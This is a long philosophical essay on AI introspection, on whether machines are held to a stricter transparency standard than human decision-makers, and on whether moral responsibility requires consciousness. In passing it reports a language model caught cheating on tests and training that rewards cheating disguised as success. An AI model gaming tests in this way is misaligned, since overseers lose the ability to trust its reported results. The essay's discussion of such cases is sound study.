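Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices no better than an observer could. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain. The advantage appeared on simple tasks and disappeared on more complex ones. In 2025, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found no such advantage when they compared models' statements about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences.

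Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activations that represented a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never claimed to notice one when he had added nothing. The model sometimes reported the injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

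In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the matching concept to the activations from before the reply, the model more often answered that it had meant the word and gave a reason, much as people in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they had not made. But the model's answer also depended on a record of its earlier internal state, which is some evidence that it has access to that state.

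A success rate of 20% under the best conditions shows only that such access is possible. Models also describe some of their processes wrongly. When Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one pathway that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. People also give imperfect accounts of how they combine facts, so this error doesn't show that the model lacks access to its own states, but it does mean that the model's description of its reasoning needs independent confirmation.

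### Indicators of consciousness

In *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues ask what several scientific theories of consciousness would each require of a computer. They draw some indicators from global workspace theory, including the workspace itself. They draw others, such as the ability to distinguish reliable perceptions from noise, from higher-order theories, which hold that a conscious state is one the system represents itself as being in. A system with more of the indicators is a stronger candidate for consciousness.

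The method avoids relying on a model's descriptions of itself. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so it could produce a convincing description of an experience whether or not it had one. In an earlier report, published in 2023, many of the same researchers judged that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. Their report predates the models discussed here.

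Some indicators concern access fairly directly. If a model has a workspace, or can monitor how reliable its own states are, that is a reason to think some of its information is available for reasoning, report and control. Inferring experience from this requires two further assumptions. The first is that running the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which Butlin and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis. If this is true, Block's robot, which is computationally identical to a person but has no experience, could not exist. The second is that at least one of the theories is correct, although researchers have tested them almost entirely on humans and other animals, often by asking people what they experienced.

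## Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

When a bank uses a scoring model to make lending decisions, critics often ask how the model works, but nobody asks how a loan officer's brain works, even though people often misreport what influenced their choices. Rejecting machines for lacking something that people also lack is a double standard. Philosophers have mostly debated this double standard in connection with transparency, which is how well others can find out why a decision-maker reached a decision. A decision can be transparent without being conscious, but the popular argument that machines should meet a benchmark of conscious deliberation faces the same charge if people often fail to meet it.

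### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. One of their examples is a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which found it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in law, medicine and finance, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate. Judges, doctors and loan officers already make decisions in these fields without being able to explain them fully.

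Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Opaque AI systems, whose inner workings nobody can fully follow, are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues think people should have some right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demands for explanations that expose a system's internal workings.

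Zerilli and colleagues use "human transparency" to mean the ability to give practical reasons, which justify an action to other people. Someone who has spent months choosing a career can usually explain the choice in a few sentences that name the deciding factor. Dennett distinguished the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires, from the design stance, which explains how a system's parts work together, and the physical stance, which relies on physics and chemistry. In an example from Zerilli and colleagues, Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving to buy a home. A list of her brain states would be a worse answer to someone asking why she stayed in.

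Officials give the same kind of explanation. A judge may list the factors behind a sentence and say how much each one counted, but this doesn't reveal how her brain arrived at those weights. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, so some of her most important judgments receive little review.

Zerilli and colleagues think machines can offer similar explanations. A system can list how much each factor counted, describe how it classified similar people, cite a similar past case, or state what would have changed the result. The example scoring model gave the applicant with two missed payments a 23% risk of default. With one missed payment, *z* would have been −4 + 0.7 + 1.4 = −1.9 and the risk about 13%, below the bank's 15% cut-off. So the bank can tell the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have secured the loan.

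That statement is certainly true of the model, because it follows from the formula. The loan officer could say the same about her own refusal and be wrong. For a large neural network, engineers usually have to produce such statements with a second program that changes the inputs and records the outputs. These statements are estimates and may also be wrong. So the first premise is true of simple models and plausible for many complex ones, but it depends on how good the available explanations are.

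### Why a designer might owe more

Some philosophers reply that people can sometimes demand more from a machine because it has a designer. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX whose crash killed 189 people. An automatic system pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor misreported the plane's angle. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and acted sensibly on that belief. This explanation omits the fact engineers most needed to know, that the system relied heavily on a single sensor.

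One argument for holding machines to a stricter standard is that everyone has a reason to make important decisions as transparent as they reasonably can. Engineers can often examine and change a program's design, whereas neuroscientists can't yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of the brain. People are also responsible for the machines they design in a way that they aren't responsible for each other's brains. On this view, machines should meet a higher standard of transparency by default, though it could be relaxed if meeting it were too burdensome.

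This undermines a claim by Zerilli and colleagues that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms could be more transparent than people. It is also a good reason to inspect machines more closely, but an engineer investigating a crash and an applicant asking about a loan need different explanations. A bank could give the applicant a short reason and let an auditor examine the model, and neither person would need the model to deliberate consciously.

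The same philosophers also argue that some networks have no reasons that anyone could report. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated arithmetical combination of pixel values that doesn't match any ordinary belief about dogs. Dennett's intentional stance applies only when ascribing beliefs helps to predict behaviour, and here it may not. A second program can produce a plausible reason, but nobody can check whether that reason matches what the network computed. They conclude that such a network has to be explained in terms of its design.

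The argument that machines face a double standard is weaker if a network can't offer any practical reasons, because it then fails a standard that people meet. However, people can't say which edges and colours they used to recognise a dog, and nobody objects. A full description of a very large network's design may be available but too complicated to explain anything.

### Reasons as commitments

Giving a reason can also affect what a person does later. If the loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him over his missed payments, she commits herself to judging other applicants by the same standard. A colleague who sees her approve someone with more missed payments and otherwise similar finances can accuse her of inconsistency. To avoid this, she may start giving missed payments the weight she claimed to give them. Philosophers call this mindshaping, because a person who describes her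 own mind also changes it. On this view, her reason may be a good guide to her later decisions even if it explains the refusal poorly.

Later experiments on choice blindness support this. People who had defended a face they had originally rejected tended to choose that face when they saw the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement and then misled some of them about how they had answered. Many accepted the false answer as their own and still held the changed attitude a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

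People tend to act consistently with the reasons they have given, even when those reasons are false. This makes them more predictable, but it doesn't tell an applicant why an officer refused him last week. It also depends on someone noticing when the officer is inconsistent, and each applicant sees only one letter. Professionals, too, can be wrong about their reasons, as the stockbrokers were when they misjudged how much weight they gave each factor.

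The argument is that people differ from systems in which one program decides and another explains, because the explaining program's output doesn't affect the deciding program. Suppose the explaining program cites age when a prediction of reoffending depends on ethnicity. The mismatch will continue until a programmer notices it, whereas a person who cited age might start to rely on it.

Language models in 2026 don't fit this description. The model that gives a reason also makes the next decision, with that reason still in its input. If it handles several loan applications in one conversation, a rule it stated about the first can influence how it treats the second, much as misleading reasoning changed the answers of models Cox and colleagues tested. But in a new conversation the rule is gone, unless other software has saved it. A model may also abandon an answer that its own reasoning supports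 when a user pressures it.

The contrast between people and machines is therefore less sharp than it was. A bank could measure the remaining difference by asking a model to explain one refusal and then giving it new applications that test the stated reason. If the model's decisions followed that reason no more closely than those of a copy that had given no reason, then the stated reason would not be affecting its decisions. Until someone has run this test on a particular model, an applicant shouldn't assume that the reasons it gives constrain its later decisions as a person's might.

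### When human flaws are easier to predict

Hill grants that opaque AI systems may be as transparent as people, but he denies that we should therefore accept their opacity. He argues that people can tolerate each other's hidden mental processes because those processes are stable, similar from person to person, and relatively safe. AI systems, he says, change quickly, learn from very different data and pursue different goals, so a system might carry out its instructions in a strange and harmful way. His extreme example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do.

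Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too, so bias alone can't justify a stricter standard for machines. Hill answers that AI may create new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them. A bank knows to check whether its officer treats people with foreign accents unfairly, but it may not think to check whether a model penalises a harmless combination of shopping habits and postcode that is common in one ethnic group.

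Hill denies that this is a double standard. He would not trust a new kind of human with important decisions either, if it evolved as fast as AI and might be as indifferent to other people's welfare. The same rule applies to people and machines, but they differ in how well they satisfy it.

This is a stronger reply than pointing out that machines are opaque, because it explains why equal opacity might carry unequal risk. How strict a standard it justifies depends on the machine. A formula with two weights has few hidden ways to go wrong, while the language model that METR caught cheating on tests went wrong in several. Human processes are also less safe than Hill's comparison suggests, since people have committed atrocities for reasons that others failed to foresee. But people have long experience of human cruelty and dishonesty, and courts and auditors have developed ways to look for them.

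Some of the original argument is also dated. Zerilli and colleagues considered whether machines need closer scrutiny because nobody can punish them for mistakes. They replied that people need the threat of punishment only because their motives can tempt them to behave badly, and that machines cannot be tempted. Developers now train many language models by rewarding successful outputs, which can also reward cheating that looks like success. So a machine can acquire something like a bad incentive even if it feels no temptation.

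### One flaw, many decisions

Zerilli and colleagues think the required level of transparency should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine decides. A flawed model can affect far more people than a flawed loan officer, but they answer that some people also have enormous influence. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and a head of government may be able to send an army to war.

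The distribution of errors matters as well as the number of people affected. Suppose that loan officers at three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants, and that they make their mistakes independently. A reliable applicant who tries all three banks has a 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 chance of being refused by all of them, or one in a thousand. If the banks instead share a model that wrongly refuses 10% of reliable applicants, the chance is one in ten, because the model makes the same mistake each time. The average error rate is the same, but the shared model leaves 100 times as many reliable applicants unable to get a loan from any of the three banks.

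The example exaggerates the difference, because officers don't make mistakes independently. If all three distrust people with a certain accent, the same applicants will fare worse at every bank. Hill's argument depends partly on such similarities between people. But people with similar biases may still judge individual cases differently, so an applicant with that accent may get a loan from an officer who is less prejudiced or in a better mood.

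Using the same model for every applicant also has an advantage, because an engineer who finds a flaw can correct it for all future applicants at once, whereas a bank has to retrain its officers one by one. Scale is therefore a good reason to test a widely used model more thoroughly than any single officer, but it does not justify requiring conscious deliberation. A model that always deliberated in the same way would still repeat its mistakes.

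### Feeling that one understands a judge

In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested whether people overestimate the transparency of human decisions. They ran three experiments, each with about 400 online participants. Some participants rated how well they understood how a human expert makes a certain judgment, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Others rated their understanding of an algorithm that makes the same judgment. Half of each group had to explain the process in detail before giving their rating. People often overestimate how well they understand something until they try to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

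| Judgment | Human: rated without explaining first | Human: rated after explaining | Algorithm: rated without explaining first | Algorithm: rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| How good a job applicant is, from a video interview | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Whether a medical scan shows disease | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

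People felt that they understood how a judge decides far better than how an algorithm does. Having to explain the decision process lowered their ratings of their understanding for both, but much more for the judge, so most of the difference disappeared.

Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that others do the same. To test this, they told some participants that predicting reoffending is easy for ordinary people and others that it is very difficult. Among those told it was easy, ratings of their own understanding fell by 1.38 points after they explained the judge's process, compared with 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, people who first described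 how they differed from a radiologist showed a smaller illusion of understanding the radiologist.

These ratings measure a feeling of understanding, not whether people's explanations were correct. Some of the original confidence may have been justified, since people share a lot of psychology with judges. After trying to explain both, people also still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm. Still, the results support the suspicion that people demand more explanation from machines partly because they think they already have one from humans.

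In six experiments with 2,664 participants, English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, asked people to predict verdicts by human and computer judges. In one experiment, a bus had killed a woman's dog, and the evidence against the bus company was either a witness who was right 85% of the time or the fact that the company ran 85% of local buses. On a seven-point scale, people rated the likelihood of a conviction at 5.30 for the computer, 4.61 for the human and 4.36 for themselves. So people may expect a computer to convict on evidence that would leave a person in doubt, before they know anything about how the computer works.

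### How long should a machine think?

*Machine Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a 2020 opinion article by Bonnefon and Rahwan, describes a version of dual-process theory that it considers popular, which associates slow thinking with explicit rules. People tend to trust machines more with tasks that seem to need rules, such as numerical problems, than with tasks that seem to need intuition, such as recognising a good joke. Bonnefon and Rahwan suggest that this may change as people get used to machines that process a lot of information at once without stating any rules.

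If people already associate machines with slow, rule-based thinking, their distrust can't come only from a belief that machines don't think carefully enough. But Bonnefon and Rahwan know of no systematic study of what people believe about fast and slow thinking, so their account is partly an assumption.

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, tested the effect of response time in seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged slower predictions to be more accurate when they came from a person but less accurate when they came from an algorithm, and they were less willing to rely on an algorithm's slow predictions. They took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. But they thought prediction was difficult for people and easy for algorithms, so they expected effort to improve accuracy only for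 people.

Bonnefon and Rahwan suggest that people may also have different ideas of what counts as slow for a machine and for a person. Fifteen seconds might seem quick for a person but slow for a machine, and after fifteen minutes people might think the machine has broken down.

People may react differently to language models. Washington Square News (2026) describes a study suggesting that people may see slower AI answers as more thoughtful. One of the researchers warned that a designer could make a model seem more capable simply by slowing it down. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* raises the same concern about undue trust in slow systems. The study doesn't overturn the earlier result, because people may treat a chatbot's advice differently from a numerical prediction, and the participants were under no time pressure. But if the finding holds up, people may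 now give machines credit for apparent deliberation, as they do with other people, even when a designer added the pause for effect and it contributes nothing to the answer.

### Intentions and outcomes

People also seem to use different evidence to judge whether an action was wrong when a machine, rather than a person, performs it. *How humans judge machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) studied this with more than 6,000 Americans. Half read only about actions by people, and the other half read only about the same actions by machines.

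Hidalgo's article *Trusting machines versus humans* describes several of the scenarios. In one, a car swerves to avoid a falling tree and hits a pedestrian. Participants judged this more harmful and less moral when the car drove itself than when a person was driving. In another, an emergency system or a person tries to evacuate a town before a tsunami. When the attempt failed, participants rated the machine's action negatively and the person's positively.

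People sometimes judged humans more harshly than machines. Participants judged a human songwriter who copied lyrics from lesser-known artists slightly more severely than a robot that did the same. The pattern was similar for biased hiring and university admissions. People usually see such acts as intentional when a human does them.

Hidalgo's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, in Scientific American, describes a statistical model that the researchers used to predict how wrong an action seemed to participants from how harmful and how intentional it seemed. Perceived harm explained nearly all the variation in judgments of machines, while judgments of people also depended on perceived intention, which changed how much the harm counted. So participants applied something close to an outcome standard to machines and partly a process standard to people. This is almost the reverse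 of the popular argument that machines should be judged by their lack of a human process.

People may see little intention in anything a machine does. If nearly every machine in the scenarios got a low score for intention, the analysis could not easily show whether intention matters when people do see it. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) examined this more directly and found that people judged machines more as they judge humans when they thought the machines had more agency, such as the ability to plan and act. Believing that machines could feel did not have this effect.

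These experiments suggest that people's confidence in human deliberation can come from a false sense of understanding, and that what people demand of machines changes with the task. They don't show which standard people ought to use. Most of them also used short descriptions of imaginary cases, and someone refused by a real bank may react differently.

### If people fail the benchmark too

If a bank's loan officer decides most applications without deliberating, letting a model do the same would treat them equally, but it wouldn't show that either is good enough. Similarly, most drivers sometimes exceed the speed limit, but that is not a reason to let self-driving cars do so. The officer's lapses also count only against the episode version of the benchmark, which requires deliberation in each decision. A model that can't stop to deliberate still fails the capacity version, which requires only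 the ability to do so.

The bank might instead expect more of the officer. It could make her record her reasons before she learns an applicant's name, or send her pairs of applications that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter. Zerilli and colleagues favour matching such requirements to the stakes. For parole or medical screening, they want regular performance checks as well as proof of qualifications, whether the decision-maker is a person or a machine. For film recommendations, certification might be enough. They would probably accept a stricter standard for machines if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulators should then try to get the best from it.

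However, requiring the officer to deliberate more could make her decisions worse, just as analysing their reasons worsened the judgments of the students who rated jams. If that happened as she came closer to the benchmark, the bank would have to ask why it had wanted her to deliberate.

The bank probably wanted its loan officer to notice relevant facts, ignore irrelevant ones, treat similar applicants alike and correct her mistakes. It can test both her and the model directly on each of these. If she can deliberate and still fail those tests, and a model can pass them without deliberating, then deliberation is a poor measure of how well either decides. This conclusion covers only the quality of decisions. An applicant might still blame the officer for a careless refusal because she could have stopped to think, and it is not obvious that anyone could blame the model in the same way.

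## Do moral action and responsibility require conscious deliberation?

Joseph Weizenbaum opposed letting computers make judicial or psychiatric decisions, even correct ones, because computers would always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Moor). His objection makes human-like conscious deliberation a condition for holding moral authority over people, or for being responsible for what happens to them, and a decision-maker could fail that condition even if all its decisions were correct.

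### Weizenbaum's objection

In the 1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements back into questions. He was disturbed that some users confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with similar programs. He argued that people learn much of what they know about each other by having human bodies, growing up among other people and facing problems that no machine faces. On this view, a judge who sends a mother to prison understands what it is to be separated from a child, and nobody could give a computer that understanding as data. Just Tech's summary of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes his distinction between deciding, a computation that someone could program, and choosing, which depends on judgement and can take account of emotions.

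Moor replied that an informed outsider can be competent, giving the example of a visiting physician who makes better medical decisions than anyone in the community she visits. He also found the word "bases" ambiguous, since it could mean a computer's internal operation or the justifications it gives. In his view, Weizenbaum had not shown that either must always be unacceptable. A computer might one day support its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

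This is a good answer to the claim that a machine must judge badly. It is weaker against the view that a convicted woman is owed a judge who knows what ten years in prison would mean to her, however well a machine chooses sentences. The example of the visiting physician doesn't answer that view, because she is an outsider to the community but still knows what it is like to be ill.

People do not always insist on personal judgement in grave matters, though. In *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, Indurkhya discusses triage, the sorting of patients by how much they would benefit from immediate treatment. Hospitals have turned triage into fixed procedures, partly so that staff do not have to agonise over each patient. Indurkhya observes that people accept such procedures when trained staff follow them but resist similar ones when a machine does. Staff following the procedure are not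 meant to deliberate about whether a patient deserves a bed either, so the machine's lack of deliberation cannot be people's only objection.

Indurkhya also gives an example that favours Weizenbaum. Australian courts long held that the land had belonged to nobody before the settlers came, until the High Court rejected this in 1992. Indurkhya argues that a program trained on past judgments could not have made such a change. This is a serious problem for a formula fitted to old cases, but it applies less clearly to language models, which also learn from writing by people who thought those cases were wrong.

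### Harm, accountability and blame

The word "responsible" has several meanings, and consciousness may matter to only some of them. Suppose a fault makes the bank's scoring model count one missed payment as ten. The model refuses a reliable applicant, who loses the house she was about to buy.

- The model is a *source of harm*, as a faulty brake would be, and somebody else has to answer for it.
- The bank is *accountable*. The applicant can demand an explanation and a correction from it, even if none of its staff did anything wrong.
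- A manager who knew about the fault and ignored it to save money is *blameworthy*. The applicant can reasonably resent what he did.

Brakes and storms can cause harm without being conscious. A bank that uses a model to decide on loans is accountable for them whether or not the model is conscious, because the bank chose to use the model and makes the loans. The case for requiring consciousness is therefore strongest for blame and praise.

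### Awareness of what matters

In *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people are directly responsible for an act only if they are aware of the facts that make it good or bad. Suppose a loan officer marks an applicant down for his accent without realising it. On Levy's view, she is not directly to blame for discriminating, though she may be to blame for something else, such as rushing.

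His reason is that awareness makes a fact available to the rest of a person's mind. If the officer doesn't notice that the accent is influencing her, her belief that accents are irrelevant cannot affect the decision, so the decision does not express her values as a whole.

Levy's condition is weaker than the benchmark because it does not require the officer to deliberate. She need not even be thinking about a fact, as long as it is guiding her and she could easily bring it to mind. In *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, Madva (2019) reads Levy as claiming that only access consciousness is relevant to responsibility and that phenomenal consciousness is unnecessary, and argues against him. If Levy is right, a machine that feels nothing could in principle meet his condition. Research on which of its own states a language model can use and report would then be relevant to whether the model meets it.

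In *Responsibility and Consciousness*, King and Carruthers (2022) accept that being unaware often excuses people or reduces their blame, but they deny that responsibility requires consciousness. These claims are compatible. If someone treads on a stranger's foot without noticing, his unawareness is good evidence that he meant no harm, and it could excuse him for that reason even if responsibility does not require awareness.

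If Levy is right and unconscious influences are common, people might be responsible for much less than they suppose. In *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, Lumer (2019) examines several kinds of unconscious influence separately and concludes that they reduce responsibility far less than they first appear to. He still thinks complex decisions need conscious thought, because unconscious processes each draw on limited information and follow associations, so they can't reliably combine many considerations. One of the findings he tries to account for is that words associated with old age affect walking speed. Doyen and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on that finding, so the threat to responsibility may be even smaller.

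### Can something that feels nothing act morally?

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes the opposite choice to Levy and treats feeling as essential. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. Véliz asks whether such a being could be a moral agent, meaning one whose actions can deserve praise or blame. She thinks it could not, and that algorithms are similar enough for the same conclusion to apply to them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

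1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, one must understand why it matters and care about it.
3. Understanding and caring about harm requires some experience of pleasure and pain.
4. Algorithms have no such experience, so they are not moral agents.

If a zombie gets off someone's foot after being told that it hurts, Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to that reason, because it has never felt pain. She also does not think a robot that carries a tired woman's groceries acts on the fact that the woman's arms ache, since it is following an instruction. She does not require people to have had every experience they respond to. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what pain is.

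The third step is the most controversial, and Semler (2025) rejects it. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler argues that moral agency depends on four capacities, and that a being could have all of them without phenomenal consciousness. MINT Lab's *Paper*, a short notice of the article, lists the capacities as action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Her *Moral Agents Unlike Us* describes hypothetical future AI systems that reason competently about morality and act on that reasoning, but have no experiences or felt emotions.

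Véliz's best reply is that a system without feelings would only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a robot programmed to avoid making people cry, as a substitute for not hurting them, would refuse to vaccinate children. Its programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but new cases would keep arising. This is a real weakness of simple rules, but Véliz's reply is a prediction about behaviour, and a system that handled the new cases well would be evidence against it. To show that even this system was not a moral agent, Véliz would have to rely on the claim that only beings with feelings can value anything.

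Some of Véliz's evidence is also out of date. She wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that an algorithm can't object to the purpose it serves. Language models now change their answers when users argue with them, and they refuse some requests on moral grounds. Véliz could say that training produced these responses and the models still don't care about anyone. But her conclusion would then depend only on the models' lack of feeling, and no longer on what they can't do.

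Even if Véliz is right, her argument does not support the benchmark, because it requires the capacity to feel rather than to deliberate. A man who pulls a child out of a pond without stopping to think acts out of concern for her, so he would meet Véliz's condition but fail the episode version of the benchmark. *AI, Consciousness, and Moral Disorientation*, an account of a philosopher's symposium talk, criticizes research in this field for concentrating too much on a narrow form of phenomenal consciousness, and defends the importance of reflection. This defense of reflection is closer to the capacity version, and to Korsgaard's view that people act for reasons because they can step back from their impulses.

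### The sociopathic soldier

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that autonomous weapons would be objectionable even if they made decisions as good as a human soldier's. They hold that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons, and that machines can't do this.

Purves and his co-authors' main example is a soldier who is unmoved by other people's suffering but is not a sadist. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) quotes it at length. The soldier joins the army of a country that is defending itself from invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He kills many enemy soldiers and always obeys the laws of war, but never for moral reasons. Purves and his co-authors think that anyone troubled by sending this man to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine. They regard this as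 a strong reason against such weapons, but one that could be outweighed, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes.

Dombrovszki objects that the same argument would count against self-driving cars, which may also have to choose who dies. Purves and his co-authors answer that cars exist for peaceful purposes and would rarely face such choices. Dombrovszki finds this unpersuasive without some account of how many lethal decisions are too many. He also argues that soldiers act within a chain of command, so it may be enough for their commanders to have the right intentions.

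*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill? (2022)* compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers. Ordinary soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but some will kill a lawful target out of hatred or revenge. A machine cannot act for right or wrong reasons, and the paper argues that being unable to act for the wrong ones makes it preferable to soldiers who fall short of the ideal.

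The sociopathic soldier is a strange example for a defender of the benchmark to use, because he is conscious and nothing in the story prevents him from weighing his options carefully and reporting how he did it. He could deliberate for an hour about which trench to attack and still give no weight to the men inside it. He lacks concern for other people, so the example shows that conscious deliberation is not enough for acting morally. Readers may also be uneasy about him partly because they suspect he would behave badly if his orders changed, although that is not in the story.

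### Huckleberry Finn

The reverse problem arises in Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, in which Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is theft from the owner. He thinks it over, feels guilty and sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, he finds he can't give Jim up and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong and blames himself for weakness.

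Nomy Arpaly, who with Schroeder made the regress argument against requiring deliberation, uses the story in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) and thinks Huck deserves praise. In the passage Véliz quotes, she says that a person is praiseworthy for doing the right thing if he does it for the reasons that make it right. During the journey Huck has come to see Jim as a friend with hopes and worries like his own. That is why he can't betray Jim, and also why betraying Jim would be wrong. If Huck had lied only to annoy the two men, he would deserve no praise.

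Huck's decision to help Jim fits what he has learned about Jim over many days, so it is not much like luck. The objection that Huck was merely squeamish, and that his feelings happened to lead him to do the right thing, would be convincing if he had helped Jim on a whim.

Huck deliberated consciously and reached the wrong conclusion, but he did the right thing anyway. If Arpaly's reading is correct, a person can act for moral reasons without reaching them through deliberation, and even against his own deliberation. The example is a weaker objection to Levy and Véliz, because Huck was capable of feeling and knew that Jim was his friend and would lose his freedom, which are the facts that mattered. His story therefore counts against making deliberation a condition of moral action, but it doesn't show that a machine that felt nothing could do what he did.

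### Forgetting

People also blame each other for things nobody deliberated about. In *Who Knew?* (2009), the philosopher George Sher describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A dispute at the school takes up her attention for hours, and she forgets the dog, which is unconscious when she returns. The dog's safety never entered her mind, so she did not weigh it against anything.

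As Semler notes, Sher argues against the view that responsibility extends only as far as awareness, which he calls the "searchlight view". Its defenders can look for an earlier moment at which the mother knowingly took a risk, such as when she decided to bring the dog on a hot day. Often there is no such moment, as in this case, where she expected to be gone for two minutes. They can then conclude, as Levy is prepared to, that she is not to blame. That conclusion is consistent with their view, but the same reasoning would excuse many other careless people, including a loan officer who forgets to pass on a document, so that an applicant loses her house.

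Those who do blame the officer usually think that she could have remembered and should have. The scoring model cannot use documents that its developers gave it no way to read, and hardly anyone thinks it should have done better. An unused ability therefore seems to make a moral difference here, and this gives the capacity version of the benchmark the explanation it needed. Semler reports that the philosopher Maureen Sie holds a view with the same structure. She does not think that each moral action requires deliberative awareness and conscious control, but she does think that being a moral agent requires consciousness.

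But deliberation is not always the ability that matters in these cases. The officer needed to remember to pass on the document, not to weigh whether she should, and she might have remembered if she had cared more about the applicant. A person who reasons slowly but is attentive to others would be less likely to forget.

### Companies and agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended what they called "mind-less morality" in 2004. They define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without being prompted, and can adapt the rules that govern those changes. An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They call an agent "accountable" if it is the source of the good or evil, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentions. Being "accountable" is therefore close to being a source of harm in the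 sense of the bank example.

Véliz thinks that identifying something as a moral agent requires treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. She also worries that if people describe programs as moral agents, the companies that design and use them may escape blame. This is a sensible warning, but one agent's responsibility doesn't cancel another's. The loan officer is a moral agent, and the bank still has to answer for what she does at work. Much of Véliz's dispute with Floridi and Sanders is about words, since they do not claim that a program deserves resentment.

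Companies are a harder case, because people do resent them. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. Philip Pettit has used the disaster to argue that a company can be at fault even when it is hard to hold any individual fully responsible. In *Group Agency* (2011), he and Christian List set three conditions for a group to be fit to be held responsible, none of which mentions consciousness: it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and judge the options, and can control which it takes.

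A defender of the consciousness requirement can reply, as with the credit committee, that a company's members are conscious. Somebody in the company can feel sorry when it apologises, and people lose money when it pays a fine. Companies are therefore an imperfect model for a machine, but they still show that blame can have a point even when its target feels nothing, because a company that expects blame may change its procedures. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* makes a similar case that military robots, which will sometimes make mistakes, would be more useful if they could interpret people's expressions of blame and respond appropriately. Véliz replies that locking a robot in a cell would only be a show, because the robot does not value its freedom. Both can be right if blame serves both to correct an agent and to give it what it deserves, since criticism could correct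 a robot whether or not the robot deserved it.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the responsibility gap in 2004. People usually hold the manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does, because either could have predicted and prevented it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither could have predicted. It then seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine, so there may be nobody to blame.

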